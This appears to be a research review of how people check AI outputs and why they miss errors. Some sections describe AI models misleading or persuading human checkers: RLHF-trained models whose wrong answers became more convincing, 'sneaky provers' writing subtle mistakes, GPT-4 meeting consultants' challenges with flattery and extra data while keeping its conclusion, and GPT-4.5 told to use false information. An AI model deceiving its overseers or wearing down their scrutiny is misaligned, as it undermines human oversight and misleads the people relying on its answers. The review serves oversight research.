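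Similar totals can hide different mistakes. Because every recommendation was a yes or a no, a recruiter who rejected a wrong one was automatically right. The published averages therefore imply roughly how many of each AI's errors got through:

| Per 100 candidates | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations that recruiters followed | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Correct recommendations that recruiters overruled | 23.2 | 18.4 |
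| Wrong decisions in total | 24.6 | 25.6 |

On these figures, the better AI made 10 fewer errors than the weaker one, but recruiters missed about six more, as we would expect if the argument for more checking is right. But the estimate for the weaker AI is hard to believe, because it implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, when they judged only 72% of candidates correctly on their own. The published accuracies are approximate, and small inaccuracies in them would change the estimate a lot, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

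### When deferring beats checking

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. Working alone, the AI that was right 85% of the time beat the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points, so they would have done better to accept all its recommendations. The weaker AI alone would have matched the recruiters who used it. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, and cites a long line of research in which a good algorithm improves human judgement but performs even better alone.

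He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one "well". They also differed in the percentages and several other phrases, so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters responded to. He is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

Collins is right about this task, and the table shows why. Recruiters with the better AI corrected about 8 of its errors per 100 candidates and overruled 18 correct recommendations. For yes-or-no decisions like these, checking improves accuracy only if

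p × (1 − m) > (1 − p) × f

where f is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the checker catches half its errors, f has to stay below about 0.5%. Few people judging from general impressions could manage that. The better the AI, the more likely it is that a second opinion from a less accurate person does harm.

The objection is much weaker where the checker has evidence. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could not look up a candidate's test score and had to guess it from a résumé, as the AI had done more accurately. An analyst can compare a revenue figure with the company's accounts, so a false suspicion wastes a couple of minutes instead of turning a right answer into a wrong one. The comparison also changes when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A hospital may accept many unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer, even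 if that lowers the share of correct decisions.

People can also rely too much on an AI where it is often wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a combined system passed to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so accepting all its answers would have given 38% accuracy. But people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Showing them the AI's top two answers helped considerably when the AI was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Sending people only the questions where the AI was weak did not help much once they could see its answers.

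### Experiments with generative AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate of a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions, whereas Dell'Acqua's AI produced only yes-or-no recommendations. Each of 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at 10%, 30% or 50% of them. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded.

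Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At the tool's past success rate, each attempt would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively. Bids rightly fell as errors increased, but less than a third as much as the value of an attempt did. Participants may have bid cautiously partly because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own skill. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

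This is evidence that people rely more on a tool that makes fewer errors, but only modestly more. It is not evidence about whether they check less carefully, because the experiment showed participants every failure and they never had to find one themselves.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied something closer to real checking. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled that an invented citation had prompted them to start verifying things again. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was either correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that passed the available tests. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the defects that passed the tests, while feeling highly confident,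 because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. The study compared kinds of error and did not vary how rare they were, so it suggests that people can miss many plausible errors even without the prevalence effect.

Searches of the recent literature found no experiment in which people check a generative AI whose error rate the researchers set below 5%. This is a serious gap because the argument concerns systems that are right 98% or 99% of the time. One likely reason is cost, since at an error rate of 1%, participants would need to check about 5,000 outputs for researchers to observe 50 errors.

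Experiments with AI reviewers can test lower error rates. In the test of over-trust in AI-written briefs, Lijo also varied the true error rate and told the reviewer what it was. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none, and it switched from none to all somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. A reviewer like this can let more errors through after the AI writing the briefs improves. If it checks everything at 5% and nothing at 2%, more errors go undetected at 2% than at 5% whenever a full check catches more than three in five. Whether people switch like this is unknown. If they do, averages taken at error rates of 10% and 50% would not reveal it.

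### From images to text

Some of what psychologists have learned from images should apply to reading, because a stricter criterion for calling something an error comes from the odds rather than from eyesight. A reader who finds a slightly odd number in a draft from a system that is nearly always right has good reason to assume the number is fine. Comparing the number with its source removes most of the ambiguity, so the criterion matters much less. It can still matter, since a few of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the evidence in front of them and explained it away.

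The tendency to give up early should also carry over to text, and may be stronger there. Searching a picture for a few more seconds takes little effort, but a reader who wants to verify a claim may have to find a document, open it and locate the right page. After 50 claims that all turned out to be correct, checking the fifty-first will seem a poor use of five minutes.

The findings on where people look are the least likely to apply to checking text. A tumour or a knife has a characteristic appearance, so someone who looks in the right place has a fair chance of recognising it, but a revenue figure for the wrong year looks like one for the right year. In Evans and colleagues' study, a second look by six specialists found every cancer that the clinic had missed, whereas six people rereading the analyst's table might all miss the same wrong number. People who check text by reading it are therefore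 likely to miss many errors even when errors are common, which leaves less room for rarity to raise the miss rate.

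## Are the errors of better models harder to recognise?

Rereading works badly when wrong answers look like right ones. Better models may produce a larger share of such answers for two different reasons.

The errors of better models can be harder to recognise for two reasons. One is *selection*. Training removes obvious errors faster than subtle ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors are subtle, even though no single error has become harder to spot. The other is *optimisation*. If training rewards a model for answers that people approve of, its wrong answers become more convincing, because convincing answers earn more reward.

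Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. Checkers miss 10% of its obvious errors and 70% of its subtle ones. An improved model then makes far fewer obvious errors and slightly fewer subtle ones:

| | Earlier model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 800 | 100 |
| Subtle errors | 200 | 150 |
| Undetected errors | 80 + 140 = 220 | 10 + 105 = 115 |
| Miss rate | 22% | 46% |

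The miss rate more than doubles, but the number of undetected errors falls by almost half. Selection cannot increase that number, because it only removes errors and leaves the rest as easy to catch as before. Optimisation can increase it by making errors more convincing, but in this example the number would rise above 220 only if checkers missed more than 88% of the improved model's errors.

Checkers may miss more of a model's errors after training because its errors have become more persuasive, or because it now gets the easy cases right and only the harder ones remain. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by looking at questions the model gets wrong both before and after training. If checkers miss more of the later errors on those questions, the loss of easy cases cannot be the reason.

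### Training for approval

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook a mistake, a wrong answer can earn a high score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program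 was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

None of the rewards measured whether an answer was really correct. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. A program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest available tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

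| Task and reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, while accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated these miss rates, which they call false positive rates, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the loss of easy questions cannot explain the rise. People did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

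Before training, the argument for a wrong answer might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, the arguments supported one answer throughout, and their invented evidence fitted the claim better. Faulty programs also came to have fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people had to rely on their own tests. One program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

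The training set-up favoured this result, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models had no access to the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to work out the answer. It could hardly learn to be correct, so it could raise its score mainly by becoming more persuasive. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either.

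Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely moved. They also found that the programming set-up had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and kept programs very short, which may have encouraged dense code.

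Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands. It is good evidence of what can happen when a reward cannot distinguish truth from plausibility, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to training where the reward can make that distinction. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Problems like the missing passages may also become more common as AI takes on harder work, because a rater who cannot follow a long proof is in much the same position as a reward model that has not seen the story.

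### Training for correct answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for reaching a known answer or passing a full set of tests, without asking people to judge. Wen and colleagues also tried this, and the miss rate rose much less than under the other rewards. But such a reward does not depend on the explanation, which can become hard to follow.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family in this way on school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve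 legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

A confusing explanation differs from a persuasive one because a reader who cannot follow a solution may reject a right answer as easily as accept a wrong one. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training on correctness produced arguments so unconvincing that people tended to say they were unsure. Such arguments take up checkers' time and cause false alarms, but they do not give checkers false confidence.

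In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) attribute unnatural text and other failures to rewards that count only what a program can score. Adding a reward for resembling human writing nearly eliminated cheating in a simple test of whether a model would exploit flaws in its scoring. But human-like writing may not be easier to check, because it could also make a wrong answer sound more natural.

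### Do explanations expose errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, devised a score for how well a model's explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters judge each answer once without the explanation and once with it. The score averages how often they are right with the explanation, across four groups of answers:

balanced verifiability = ¼ × (W₁ + W₂ + R₁ + R₂)

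When raters saw no explanation, they accepted the wrong answers in W₁ and rejected those in W₂. They rejected the right answers in R₁ and accepted those in R₂. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0 on W₁ and W₂ and 1 on R₁ and R₂, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing. An average of 1 means that raters always reach the right verdict. Under ordinary accuracy, someone who accepts every answer would score 90% if the model were right 90% of the time.

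Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions, with three other language models as raters. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Verifiability | Wrong answers caught, if first accepted (W₁) | Wrong answers caught, if first rejected (W₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 0.76 | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 0.80 | 60% | 76% |
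| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88% | 0.79 | 51% | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 93% | 0.63 | 7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.57 | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 0.64 | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 0.65 | 16% | 36% |

Raters caught a far smaller share of the errors made by the four most accurate models. Model size does not explain this, because Qwen3, one of the four, is about as small as the three weakest models. But models whose errors were harder to catch did not always have more undetected errors. Raters missed at least 24% of Llama 3.1's errors, or about 5% of all its answers. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong only 4% of the time, so it would have had fewer undetected errors even if raters had missed them all.

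Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models, Tulu and OLMo, through their training. They conclude that accuracy improves greatly while verifiability stays flat or gets worse. This conclusion fits the wrong answers better than it fits overall verifiability, which was higher at the end of training than at the start for both models on all four sets of questions. On GSM8K, for example, Tulu's accuracy rose from 32% to 88% and its verifiability from 0.74 to 0.84, because its explanations became much more useful for confirming right answers. However, raters' success at catching its wrong answers fell from 70% to 66% on those they had first accepted, and from 90% to 83% on those they had first rejected. For OLMo, one of these two rates rose and the other fell.

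The paper attributes part of the decline to preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers people prefer and may make its wrong answers more fluent. Selection could also contribute, because Tulu's errors on GSM8K fell by nearly half in that stage and the ones that disappeared may have been the easiest to spot. Grouping answers by the raters' first verdict removes some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all.

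The figures for wrong answers are also imprecise. For the finished Tulu model on GSM8K, different parts of the paper give 66%, 51% or 42% as the share of initially accepted wrong answers that were then caught. That range is wider than the fall from 72% to 60% that Zhu and colleagues attribute to preference training. Each set has only 200 questions, so a model that is right 98% of the time gets about four wrong per run.

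To check that the model raters behaved like people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge 40 answers to competition maths problems. The students agreed moderately well with the models. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation, so the explanations did not help them. This supports using models as raters for such problems, but it does not show that people find stronger models' errors harder to catch.

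### Penalising the errors that people miss

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used human judges to compare versions of one small model that answers questions about images. Ten people judged whether sentences from the model's descriptions matched the images. They detected 70% of the original model's errors, but only 60% after reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy alone. After training that also penalised errors people find hard to spot, they detected 77.2%.

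The penalised training worked as follows.

1. Five people judged each claim about an image, with a limit of 20 seconds. The share who judged it correctly, a, measured how easy the error was to spot. Four in five people rejected the claim that a cloudy sky was clear, for example, but only one in five rejected the claim that a boat was wooden.
2. The model answered each question eight times, and another model marked the answers right or wrong.
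3. A right answer earned 1 point. A wrong answer lost λ × (1 − a) points, where λ is the strength of the penalty. At the starting value of 0.5, an error that one person in five had spotted cost 0.4 points, and one that everybody had spotted cost nothing.
4. The training program adjusted the model towards the answers that scored above the average of their group of eight.
5. It then compared the model's recent errors, weighted by 1 − a, with a fixed limit. It raised λ if they were above the limit and lowered it if they were below, and the cycle began again.

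Nothing in this procedure rewards a model for making its errors easier to see. It discourages errors where people are most likely to miss them, and so pushes against selection. Pang and colleagues' test questions, which they divided into those built around obvious errors and those built around elusive ones, allow a rough check:

| | Original model | Accuracy-only training | Training with the penalty |
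|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, obvious group | 46.6% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Wrong answers, elusive group | 67.3% | 43.2% | 34.9% |
| Elusive share of these errors | 48% | 59% | 55% |
| Description errors that people detected | 70% | 60% | 77.2% |

The third row assumes that the test questions have the same mix as the whole dataset. Accuracy-only training removed 58% of the errors in the obvious group but only 36% of those in the elusive group. This selection left a larger share of elusive errors, which fits the drop in detection from 70% to 60%. The penalty then reduced the elusive share, but it stayed above its original level, while detection rose well above its own starting point. Selection therefore explains only part of the improvement, and chance or some other effect must account for the rest.

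Accuracy-only training probably still reduced the number of undetected errors. The miss rate rose from 30% to 40%, but the model made 42% fewer errors on the test questions, more than the 25% needed to offset the higher miss rate.

The human test was small, with 100 wrong sentences from each version of the model, so chance could account for some of the gap between 70% and 60%. There was only one correct sentence for every ten wrong ones, so a person inclined to reject everything would have done well. Pang and colleagues also told the models to describe images boldly and guess at unclear details, and errors in ordinary use may be different.

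### Rewarding answers that a weak checker can verify

Prover-verifier games address the explanation directly. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for yes-or-no problems, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted them to written maths solutions. A strong model (the prover) writes solutions, and a much weaker one (the verifier) estimates whether they are right.

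The verifier first learns from solutions to problems with known answers. The prover is then rewarded for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in a helpful role and wrong solutions in a sneaky role. In the next round, the verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same tricks stop working. Ideally, the helpful prover ends up writing only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them (*completeness*) and rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (*soundness*).

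Training for approval also rewards a model for convincing a judge, but the game checks the convincing answers against the truth and keeps training the judge to recognise the deceptive ones.

By the end of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model before training. The prover had gained about half as much accuracy as it would have if rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for clarity a *legibility tax*. The game worked only with a verifier of suitable strength. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The game also produces a sneaky prover that is good at subtle mistakes. In a pilot study with some design flaws, contractors judged its solutions less accurately as the rounds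 went on.

The legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions easy to check, may be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weak verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. On school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained by the ordinary prover-verifier game. That comparison may exaggerate the tax, since the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether they help a human checker.

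Zhu and colleagues tried to improve explanations without retraining the model. Their *reflect-and-rephrase* method has a model compare a maths solution with several alternatives, note where they differ, and rewrite the explanation to point out the doubtful steps while leaving the answer unchanged. This raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models they tested, mainly by helping raters catch wrong answers. It did not work consistently on factual questions, where a model may repeat the same false claim in every alternative. For those questions, *oracle-rephrase* splits the explanation into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one, and adds a visible note to any that are false or uncertain. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

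Clearer writing alone was not enough to make answers easier to verify. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text all made answers harder to verify on GSM8K and had small or mixed effects elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also made the answers a model was least confident in sound less certain. This worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was wrong. The successful methods added information about where the errors might be, so they are forms of checking. Anyone with a model that can identify the false claims could also use it to correct the answer.

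### Is the decline inherent in better models?

Whether a model is optimised for approval depends on the reward that developers choose. Selection is harder to avoid, because developers who rely on people or simple tests to find errors will tend to remove the noticeable ones first, whatever their intentions.

Even so, greater accuracy does not always make the remaining errors harder to catch. On competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 47%, yet raters in Zhu and colleagues' study caught a larger share of Maverick's errors. They caught 78% of Maverick's wrong answers that they had first accepted, compared with 62% of Llama 3.1's. They caught about 80% of the other wrong answers for both models. Pang and colleagues' penalty made the image model's errors easier to detect and also slightly improved its overall accuracy.

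Whether errors become harder to recognise therefore depends largely on what developers measure and reward. They currently have stronger reasons to train for accuracy, which benchmarks measure, and approval, which keeps customers, than for verifiability. Training for verifiability also takes more resources. Pang and colleagues needed 65 volunteers to judge the claims in a dataset of fewer than 3,000 questions, and prover-verifier games need problems with known answers. None of the human tests described here used a model close to the best of late 2026, so it remains uncertain how hard those models' errors are for people to catch.

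Better training also cannot make every error visible from the text alone. A model trained to give checkable answers could cite the page of the accounts that each figure in the market report comes from. This would make checking quicker, but somebody would still have to look the figures up.

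## What does a persuasive wrong answer do to the person checking it?

*Persuasiveness* is how readily people accept an output, whether or not it is true. To catch a wrong answer, a person has to doubt it, look for evidence and read that evidence correctly, and many people also question the model. A persuasive wrong answer can interfere with each of these steps. The result is *over-reliance*, or accepting an AI output when it is wrong.

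### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People usually start checking an answer when they realise they don't know whether it is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice changes this. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

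In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat that used prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Nobody had to consult the model in these experiments, but most people did for nearly every question.

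In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| | No advice, no money | Advice, no money | No advice, money | Advice, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
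| Wrong | 38% | 92% | 34% | 79% |

With no money at stake, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 20 from people who would otherwise have been right, so the advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Having money at stake made people more careful and doubled the share of right answers among those who saw the advice. Even so, on these figures, those who saw the advice lost about 39 cents each over the six questions, while people without it lost about 4 cents.

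The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong, so these results don't measure the net effect of AI. If the model had usually been right, following it just as readily would have made people more accurate. When the researchers gave three leading models the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right.

Participants did not know that this model was bad at film details, so those used to chatbots that answer such questions correctly had some reason to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that people cannot have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong. Someone who reaches a rare error while checking a very accurate system is in much the same position as those participants. But as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice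 is usually right.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who already know the answer are harder to mislead. In the study, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability. An AI assistant then advised each student on five of them, either in a short text conversation or in a one-line hint. On four, the assistant was always right or always wrong, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it argued against an answer the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

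This is the share of students who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received no feedback could not tell a good assistant from a bad one, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Feedback helped students stop trusting a bad assistant, but it also made them more likely to believe a good assistant's first mistake. Someone checking a system that rarely errs is in the same situation. The track record covered only four questions, and each figure in the table comes from only about 50 students. The researchers had also told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as it could and to use false information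 if necessary. A model that has simply made a mistake may defend it less forcefully.

The students had some ability to judge arguments. On the first four questions, when they disagreed with the assistant and had no feedback, a conversation persuaded them 81% of the time if the assistant was right and 48% if it was wrong. Hints produced no such gap, so the difference came from the conversation rather than from how plausible the answers looked. But in two other experiments, where the assistant argued about questions students were unsure of, false arguments worked as well as true ones. People mostly ask AI about things they don't know, and those are the questions on which they are least able to tell false arguments from true ones.

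Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with humans as advisers. When arguing for a false answer on the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people and the human advisers persuaded 33%. GPT-5's messages were typically four times as long. However, the human advisers were ordinary participants defending positions that the researchers assigned at random. Results from other studies vary widely, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that models are more or less persuasive than people overall.

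### Research that confirms the error

Someone who doubts a wrong answer and looks it up may end up believing it more. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

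The freelancers ended up right on 74% of the questions without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right on 75%. After a total of roughly 1,700 hours of research, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

Their written explanations show how this happened. One person wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Others found support for part of the model's explanation and took that as support for its conclusion. The suggested questions were little help. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39% of those written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

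Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 81%. Someone who exposes an error should lower theirs to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%. People who weigh evidence correctly should not, on average, grow more confident in wrong answers. The freelancers did, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so it is also possible that the online sources for those questions were unusually misleading.

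The same mistake is easy to make with the market report. An analyst who doubts a revenue figure might read about the company, find that the report describes its products and markets correctly, and feel reassured. But that description would be just as accurate if the figure came from the wrong year. A useful test, such as comparing the figure with the accounts for the right year, would probably come out differently if the answer were wrong.

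The freelancers had no such simple test. Recchia and colleagues had reworded many of the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text, and the freelancers lacked the training to interpret much of what they found. Experts might have done better. The results suggest that people researching an unfamiliar field may find relevant sources but be unable to tell easily whether those sources contradict the answer.

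### Questioning the model

Asking the model to justify its answer is quicker than looking for evidence elsewhere, but it is not an independent check. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study that shows how a model can respond to such a request. For the study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 staff at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. The staff were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

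When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion, then told the consultant "it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

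The study is better evidence of how the model behaved than of how much harm it did. Walsh gives no figures for how often the consultants gave in, or how often a challenge exposed a real mistake. Accounts also differ on the size of the study. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, perhaps counting those who never challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology in education, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily defending an error when it stood by its recommendation.

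A model should stand by a right answer when a user objects. If it always backed down, or never did, its response would not help the user tell whether the answer was right. Questioning helps only if the model defends right answers more often, or more convincingly, than wrong ones. To show whether questioning GPT-4 was useful, the consultancy study would have had to compare how GPT-4 responded when it was right with how it responded when it was wrong.

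Some evidence suggests that long conversations with a model don't help people answer questions correctly. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone, and credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the factual-knowledge questions, they found that accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, and that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong.

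Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the mistakes. But the pattern suggests a simpler explanation for the original success: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong. As models improve, there are fewer such questions, and people who defer on everything else will catch few of the remaining errors.

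### Are persuasive models less accurate?

An answer can be persuasive because its evidence is good, but inaccurate answers can be persuasive too. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change people's minds on 707 political issues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that the more persuasive a model was, the less accurate its information tended to be. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%.

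The most persuasive models filled their arguments with claims that a reader could in principle check. The density of these claims accounted for about half of the differences in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain. However, the experiments measured political opinions, which people can change without accepting an error, and the participants were not looking for mistakes. The findings therefore do not show that people would miss a larger share of a model's errors in ordinary checking if the model were more persuasive.

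A persuasive wrong answer might take longer to check because it makes more claims. An answer with 20 factual claims looks better supported than one with three, but at two minutes a claim it takes 40 minutes to check instead of six. Readers who check none of the claims may still believe the evidence is solid. GPT-4 tended to add data when the consultants challenged it, which would also have given them more to check.

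An answer's tone can also influence people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone, and immediate feedback on their accuracy only partly corrected this. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and let well-written errors pass. But the tasks and scoring methods changed between rounds, so it is unclear from this study how much of this was due to the writing itself.

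### Two models on opposite sides

The discussion so far concerns people who hear an argument for only one answer. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with a model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for people who used it after reading both arguments and 69% for people who used it without them.

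In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. It is one of the main proposals for *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, optimised debaters for persuasiveness alone, without telling them which answers were correct. Judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. When judges heard from only one adviser, however, they agreed more often with more skilled advisers and became less accurate.

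In this kind of experiment, where a lone adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a stronger adviser makes the judge less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a weak adviser's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge is then correct 65% of the time. If a stronger adviser raises those rates to 90% and 80%, the judge is correct only 55% of the time. Acceptance rises by 20 points for right answers but by 40 points for wrong ones, which had more room to gain because the judge accepted fewer of them to begin with.

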